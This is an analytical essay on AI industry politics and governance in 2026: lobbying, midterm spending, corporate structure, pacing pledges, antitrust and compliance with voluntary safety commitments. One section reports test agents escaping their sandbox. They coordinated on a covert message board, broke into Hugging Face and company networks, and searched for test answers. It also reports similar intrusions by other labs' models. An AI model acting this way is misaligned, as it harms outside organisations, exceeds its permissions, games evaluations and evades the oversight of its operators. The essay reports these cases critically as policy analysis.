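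The delay might last only a few months, though, and OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Fried suggested in June that OpenAI's unusual structure could make it hard to list at a good price, in which case the company might ask state attorneys general to modify the terms of its 2025 restructuring. Staying private also lets it avoid the legally enforceable disclosures that Anthropic has had to make. Investors and the public would learn more about OpenAI's risks from a prospectus than from a promise to work on safety.

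### Lobbying

Companies must report how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*).

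Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million. That brings the nine-month totals to roughly $5.6 million for Anthropic and about $3.8 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, while Google's was about the same as in earlier years.

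These sums are very small for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, so it spent about 13 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue. But even a small lobbying budget can bring a large return. If a law would cost a company $500 million, cutting the law's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $5 million to the company on average. A company that spends $2 million might care little about the law, or it might expect $2 million to be enough.

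The companies also lobby on a wide range of subjects. Anthropic's included children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI raised copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity testing and antitrust protection for rivals that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Companies do not have to report which side they took or how hard they pressed, though journalists can sometimes find out. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against overriding state AI laws, which angered White House officials. This matched Anthropic's public position at the time, and the company had little to gain from annoying the administration.

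### The midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), its biggest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, supported stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First's network, on condition that it did not spend the money on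 elections. The condition may have had little effect if the gift freed other donors' money for campaigning.

Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Official records show much less. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed Federal Election Commission filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Arab48 puts their later spending, up to the last days of the campaign, at about $8.5 million. Late advertising probably explains some of the gap. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware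 companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Public First spent $15 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost in June, but one race can't show how well such spending works, and he said the fight had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

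In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, but many were running in safe seats. Only about 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future lost most of the riskier races it spent on, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican candidate. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was elected to Congress.

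Meta concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California to support candidates friendly to the industry, and it promised tens of millions of dollars. Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. Federal policy also affects his rocket, satellite and electric car businesses, so the total doesn't indicate his views on AI regulation.

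### Comparing the money with the positions

| Developer | Money | Public position | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | President's $25 million to Leading the Future; about $3.8 million on lobbying in nine months | One national law, with compulsory audits | Well on a national law, poorly on audits |
| Anthropic | Millions to a pro-regulation nonprofit; $1 million from its chief executive; about $5.6 million on lobbying in nine months | Binding rules for all large developers | Well |
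| Meta | Highest lobbying total in the third quarter; committees for state candidates | Opposed SB 1047 and refused the European code | Well |
| Google | About $6.5 million on lobbying in six months | Opposed SB 1047 and signed the European code with reservations | Unclear |
| xAI | Musk's $445 million | Musk leaned towards SB 1047; xAI sued over Colorado's law | Unclear |

Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI can truthfully say the donation was not its own. But he is the company's president, and the network he funded attacked the author of a state safety law before OpenAI endorsed audits in a federal bill. Brockman then withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million in September, the New York Times reported, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. He may have changed his mind about regulation or noticed how unpopular AI money had become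 with voters.

Anthropic's political spending is consistent with its public statements, but neither establishes the company's motive. Donations also reveal little about which kind of law a donor wants. Candidates backed by Public First might vote for a bill that lets government block AI releases or for one that only requires disclosure, and a donor could be satisfied with either.

### Does commercial pressure wear down safety governance?

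The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a share is worth 100 while a company stays careful, and a bidder who plans to drop the safeguards offers 110. A shareholder would pay 50 to keep the safeguards, but she thinks her decision has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the outcome. Selling gains her 10 for an expected loss of only 0.05, so she sells. If the others reason the same way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect such a bid may drop the safeguards themselves to keep their jobs.

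*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's charters weaken ordinary shareholders, when the companies needed more protection from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own stakes. A company can't replace these groups as easily as it can replace investors.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs and supplied the computing power OpenAI relied on. Many employees also held equity, and a planned sale of their shares was in doubt. Although the board had no shareholders to answer to, it reinstated Altman within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

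Fried and Reiter describe a similar case at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors stopped renewing the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell there, against the directors' wishes. In both cases, the guardians had real legal power but lost it because they used it.

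The history of OpenAI supports the argument only partly, because outsiders don't know why the employees sided with Altman. They might have been protecting their shares or trusted him more than a board that had not explained itself. The article acknowledges that its explanation is speculative. AI employees with valuable stock have also pushed for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way of pacing development, according to The Business Times.

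Anthropic's share structure also answers some of the objections. A hostile bidder cannot buy control while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, which rules out the route Hart and Zingales described. Employees get most of their Class E votes by pledging shares to charity, so the people with the most votes have also given up the most money. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The remaining fifth is still a fortune, but the pledge leaves them much less to gain from a reckless release.

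The company's conduct has been mixed. It refused the Pentagon's demand in February 2026 at considerable risk to its business, although government agencies supplied less than 1 per cent of its revenue. It also dropped its pledge to pause if its models advanced faster than safety research. The theory predicts this sort of change, but a company run entirely by sincere people might also have made it if they thought they would do more good by competing carefully than by pausing.

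The founders' control will also end eventually. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once most of them have gone, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make a takeover harder. The Trust will then matter far more, and its members may think differently from today's founders. Founders who fear what their successors might do have good reason to put outside oversight into a contract or statute while four of them can still decide it. The Harvard article concludes more generally that citizens who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

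## Accidents, staff protest and public opinion before the September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which they could have done at any time. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind backed slower development the same day. In the preceding eight weeks, OpenAI had disclosed that it lost control of some of its models during testing, more than a thousand AI workers had signed a petition, and a researcher had publicly resigned. The dates help show which of these events influenced the companies, although several came too close together to separate their effects.

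### The breakout at OpenAI

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without constant supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full abilities, it left off some of the safeguards it puts on its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong. In May one agent in OpenAI's tests left a note in a software service that the others also used, and the agents turned the service into a message board. Late that month an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet use, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and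 restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, and then into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

About 1,200 agents escaped and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents had found the expected answer days earlier but carried on because they wrongly reasoned that the grader would also check how they had got it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

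The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A government test before release, like the voluntary review the US set up in early August, would therefore have missed it, and catching it would have required monitoring inside the company.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented". According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a breach too. The Business Times reported that none of these incidents did significant damage. In an earlier episode, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants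 outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about it until researchers found it.

### The July staff statement

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

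On 28 July the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (Gottheimer, 2026), in which the congressman cited the breakouts and called for mandatory rules.

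Most of this was hardly protest. The signatories made no demand of their employers, so a manager could sign without giving up anything. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded sympathetically on the same day, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Google offered only a general sentence about developing AI safely.

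Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories signed the statement anonymously, which suggests that some thought signing was risky. Some signatories also wanted more than the statement requested. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his name that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### The week of the pledges

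Pressure increased on 3 September, when the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that outside parties could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that this would not replace legislation. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they asked companies to act first.

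Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th or 9th. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he had signed the July statement. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its safety methods work, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but he kept his job. On the 9th Anthropic disclosed the fourth of its own break-ins.

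OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had posted a warning that companies should be coordinating to slow down "as needed". On Friday the 11th, Altman said OpenAI was also considering slower development, preferably together with the rest of the industry.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning. He attributed his new caution to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continued.

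He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer should give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Third, democracies should seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. ABC News reports that he considered a ban on using AI to make biological weapons the easiest of these agreements to reach, shared testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself the hardest.

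Anthropic committed to the first step and promised that the evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control. The other two steps depended on rivals and governments, so Anthropic was not promising to slow down on its own.

### Rivals agree and the president refuses

Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman committed his company to anything, and outsiders could later check whether OpenAI kept his promise. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed independent auditors the next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and added that a handful of companies must not end up controlling the technology.

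President Trump rejected the idea. He wrote on the 14th that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that he said pleased only China. He also called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who thinks the risks are overblown (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium and wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety.

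David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, replied more sharply. He wrote that if unreleased models were so frightening, companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. So by mid-September the two governments that mattered most had opposed the second and third steps, and the companies controlled only the first. Trump did support outside evaluators at the end of the month, in the voluntary White House accord.

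### What voters wanted

AI had become a political liability before the November midterms, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Many voters opposed new data centres, and others feared for their jobs or their children's education. An evaluator inside Anthropic addresses none of these complaints. Companies responding to the public's main worries would probably have made promises about electricity bills and employment.

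Public support for regulation also has to change how people vote before it puts pressure on legislators. Suppose 70 per cent of a district's 100,000 voters want stricter AI rules, but only 1 per cent of that group choose a candidate for that reason, which gives 700 votes. If 4 per cent of the other 30,000 vote on the issue, opponents of stricter rules have 1,200 votes, and a candidate who sided with the majority would lose a net 500. Pollsters who only ask whether government should regulate AI would miss this, so it is more useful to ask what people would give up for regulation or how they rank it against prices and health care.

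The midterm results provide little evidence about whether AI moved votes, because the two AI-focused spending networks put little of their direct spending into competitive races. Democrats gained control of Congress, but voters had many other reasons for choosing them. The election came seven weeks after the pledges, so it could have influenced them only through companies' expectations.

### Testing the causes against the dates

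| Event | Date in 2026 | Distance from the 12 September pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asks for an option to slow or pause AI | 4 June | 100 days before |
| Anthropic files a draft for its stock-market listing | Early June | About 14 weeks before |
| OpenAI discloses the breakout | 21 July | 53 days before |
| House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 51 days before |
| Staff publish their statement | 28 July | 46 days before |
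| State sponsors call for a pacing framework | 3 September | 9 days before |
| Coxon resigns | 8 or 9 September | 3 or 4 days before |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis reply | 12 September | Hours after |
| Midterm elections | 3 November | 52 days after |

Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic said in June that the world should be able to slow down or briefly halt dangerous AI work. A few days later, Amodei called for a regulator that could block releases. The July breakout came after both requests, so it cannot explain them. It could explain why Anthropic then gave up some control of its own, since in June it had asked only governments to act.

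The accident fits OpenAI's behaviour much better. Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI who felt this breach "viscerally" and paused the company's training. He was talking publicly about pacing within about a week of the disclosure. The accident also helps explain why both companies specifically offered access for evaluators. OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs in May without understanding them, and an outsider with the same access might have asked more questions. OpenAI had also just let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident, so it had some idea of what such access involved.

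Coxon's resignation came so close to the essay that it probably affected the date, but it is less likely to have changed the policy. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over several months, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Both men had reason to deny giving in to a critic, but earlier statements by Pachocki and Altman support their account of the timing. The wider influence of staff cannot be separated from that of the accident, because the researchers who spoke up were also reacting to the accident.

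Some evidence suggests that the companies were trying to forestall a law. Developers made their promises while a bill was before Congress, and the evaluators would have no power to stop a model. Johnson preferred to let companies lead, so the promises could have helped to delay a law. But Amodei wrote that the "most effective method of pacing" was regulation covering every US frontier developer, including unwilling ones. A company trying to avoid a law would be unlikely to recommend one in the same essay. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not withdraw their promises when Trump came out against regulation, although they may have expected the next Congress to be stricter.

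Pressure from rivals is the one effect that the sequence of events shows clearly. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators first, OpenAI followed, and Altman's post explicitly answered Amodei's. Andrew Hall had predicted this kind of pressure. Copying can't explain why Anthropic went first, but Anthropic also gave up less by making its promise if it expected OpenAI to match it.

Anthropic had filed its draft prospectus in early June, according to The Decoder, and went public in November. The essay was published between those dates, and a sceptic would see it as an advertisement, since warning of a product's enormous power also tells investors that the product is powerful. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough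 to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also thinks invited evaluators are a poor imitation of bank regulators, who are effective because they are backed by government penalties.

Karpf is right to raise the listing, but marketing does not explain everything. OpenAI made nearly the same promise while postponing its own listing to at least 2027, so an imminent share sale cannot explain both companies' promises. Technology stocks slipped on the Monday after the essay because investors feared a slower build-out. Companies also usually avoid advertising that their products broke into strangers' computers. More plausibly, the listing influenced which sacrifices Anthropic was prepared to make. The company let in evaluators, a small sacrifice, and made any slowdown conditional on others.

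Sacks's explanation, fear of lawsuits, accounts for a company slowing its own work but not for its wanting rivals to slow down, since Anthropic would not be sued over OpenAI's agents. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains that part better, arguing that strict rules would burden newcomers and protect the leaders. Amodei's essay is also consistent with a sincere fear of a race. He has since pressed the case in a second essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists its principles for legislation, which include testing, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Incumbents might gain from audits that newcomers can't afford, but a speed limit would constrain the leading companies first.

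### Why nobody wanted to slow down alone

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. The signatories' phrase about competitive pressure could describe this or a milder problem that is easier to solve.

Suppose two developers each gain 2 if both race, 3 if both slow down, and 0 if one slows alone. If the one that keeps racing then gains 4, racing is better whatever the other does, so talking will not help and they need a penalty for racing. But a lone racer still risks a disaster. If that risk lowers its gain to 2.5, each developer prefers to slow down when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will. With three rivals, any one of whom could spoil the arrangement, it would need to be about 93 per cent sure of each.

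In the milder case, evaluators inside every company could make a difference even without the power to stop anything, because they could tell each developer whether the others were keeping their word. That gives Amodei's first step a purpose beyond catching accidents, and gives him a reason to want permission to talk to his rivals.

A company can slow down alone for a short time, despite the claim that none can. OpenAI held up training of its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks without any agreement, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. A company with a lead of a few months can pause briefly without losing that lead, but it could not pause for a year.

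### The antitrust question

Amodei said it would help if the government mediated between the companies or at least enabled them to talk, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied on 13 September that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. Their positions were largely compatible, because a company can invite in evaluators without anyone's permission, while a joint limit on how fast companies improve their models may need government clearance. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), a lawyer's article, describes the waiver as allowing competitors to discuss such a limit.

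The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that nobody could defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A pacing agreement would face much the same objection, though its defenders could answer that a catastrophe would hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies.

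On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied mainly on the public posts of 12 September and also cited the July staff statement. They accepted that any company may slow its own work for safety, but objected to the "shortcut" of doing so collectively.

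The weakest part of the subscribers' case is the alleged agreement. Musk's three words bound nobody, and Altman promised evaluators, not slower models. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because the law generally lets competitors jointly petition the government, even for a rule that would limit competition. The subscribers would also have to show how much better their chatbots would otherwise have been. But the suit makes it riskier for the companies to turn their public agreement into a real one. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes the subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, arguing that safety should not rest on "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Many supporters of binding oversight would agree.

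The waiver would need to be law to protect the companies fully. If the Justice Department only promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue, and successful antitrust plaintiffs normally collect three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to actual losses for joint research ventures that register with the government, but Holland & Knight consider its protection partial. They add that directors who agreed to slow down might face claims of breaching their duties to shareholders.

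PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Their concern is reasonable, because safety talks between companies could easily turn to release dates and prices. A waiver could reduce this risk by requiring a government official to attend the meetings and the minutes to be published.

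A statute that limited every developer would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to join voluntary talks. So a developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a legal reason to prefer binding rules to a private agreement, and the lawsuit strengthened that reason.

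## Whether developers kept their voluntary promises

The September 2026 pledges are too recent to judge, but developers have made formal safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them, with mixed results. Anthropic rewrote its most demanding promise, to stop building models it could not make safe, before it ever required the company to stop.

### The 2023 White House commitments

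Seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen promised to test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief could use them to run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had not explained how test results would affect a decision to release a model.

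Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point if they found public evidence that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

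| Signed | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

(The paper gives Adobe 36.7 per cent in its list of scores, but its averages work only if Adobe scored 50.)

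The average score was 53.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 signatories scored higher than the later 2023 group because they already worked in ways that fitted the promises. The July group had a little more time to publish evidence, but both groups had at least 15 months. But being a large developer with a safety staff probably mattered more than signing early. Inflection signed in July 2023 but scored like the later group, and it was the only one of the first seven signatories outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The forum's six members averaged 74.4 per cent and everyone else 40.7.

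The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but its own company scores average 17. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points available. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, since describing defences in detail helps thieves. But for each of the three items, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could presumably have disclosed something.

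Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum on risks because they belonged to a government consortium. The eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures. Leaving out those four items for those eight companies lowers the overall share of points from 53 to 50 per cent.

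### From Seoul to mid-2026

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

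Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which a company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, some drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the frameworks' wording was often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company that had kept its promise to publish a framework was also following it.

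The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the year's broadest scoring of AI developers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI.

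These grades reflect how good the institute's experts judged a company's practices to be, whether or not it had promised them. For the White House scores, Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised. The institute's experts also used news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. OpenAI could therefore satisfy 25 of the 30 White House items and still get a C, and the C does not mean that it kept fewer promises in 2026 than in 2024.

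Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. A panel of sceptics would probably have graded more generously. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers add their own safeguards. That may be fair for some indicators, but Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and could have published the framework it had promised while still releasing open models.

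The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Most of its other low grades were for missing or weak practices, which are not necessarily broken promises.

### What a score can and cannot show

Both sets of scores depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish a company that had done nothing from one that had acted without disclosing it. The Future of Life Institute had the same problem and also had to assume that the companies' own reports were true.

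A point for taking a step does not show that the step worked. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety groups, but encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. OpenAI had the highest White House score, but in 2026 it lost control of about 1,200 agents during its own testing. The institute's reviewers had noticed a related weakness before OpenAI disclosed the breakout. OpenAI's outside testers finished testing a model only after staff had been using it widely inside the company.

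It is harder still to know whether a company would have taken the same steps without the promise. If signatories' scores rose from 45 to 70 after they signed, while the scores of similar companies that signed nothing rose from 35 to 55, then 20 of the signatories' 25 points might have come from customers, insurers or general alarm about AI, leaving 5 for the pledge. Wang and colleagues had neither scores from before 2023 nor a group of companies that had not signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of comparison in their study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care code.

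Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for more precise promises, fit them to what each company does, and have companies report publicly within months on how they kept them. These changes would make scoring easier but would not supply a comparison group.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise to stop. It committed the company to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models, and left the highest levels mostly undefined until Anthropic knew more.

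Anthropic kept some of these promises even though doing so was a real burden. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which includes filters that block questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. But that same month it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2024 it had admitted some smaller lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

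Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a more general requirement that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe.

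Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. About once a year, an outside party will check whether the company followed its own procedures. Outsiders must also review any risk report that covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, if the public version leaves out important information. By April, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals, including one to start some ambitious security research projects.

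Anthropic kept a promise to delay in certain situations, which an appendix to the policy defines.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival at that level has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are as good |
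| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The appendix does not mention the last situation, but it follows from the others and is the one that most worries people about a race. Anthropic kept the promise for situations where a delay would set it back least, because it has a lead or its rivals are taking safety measures too.

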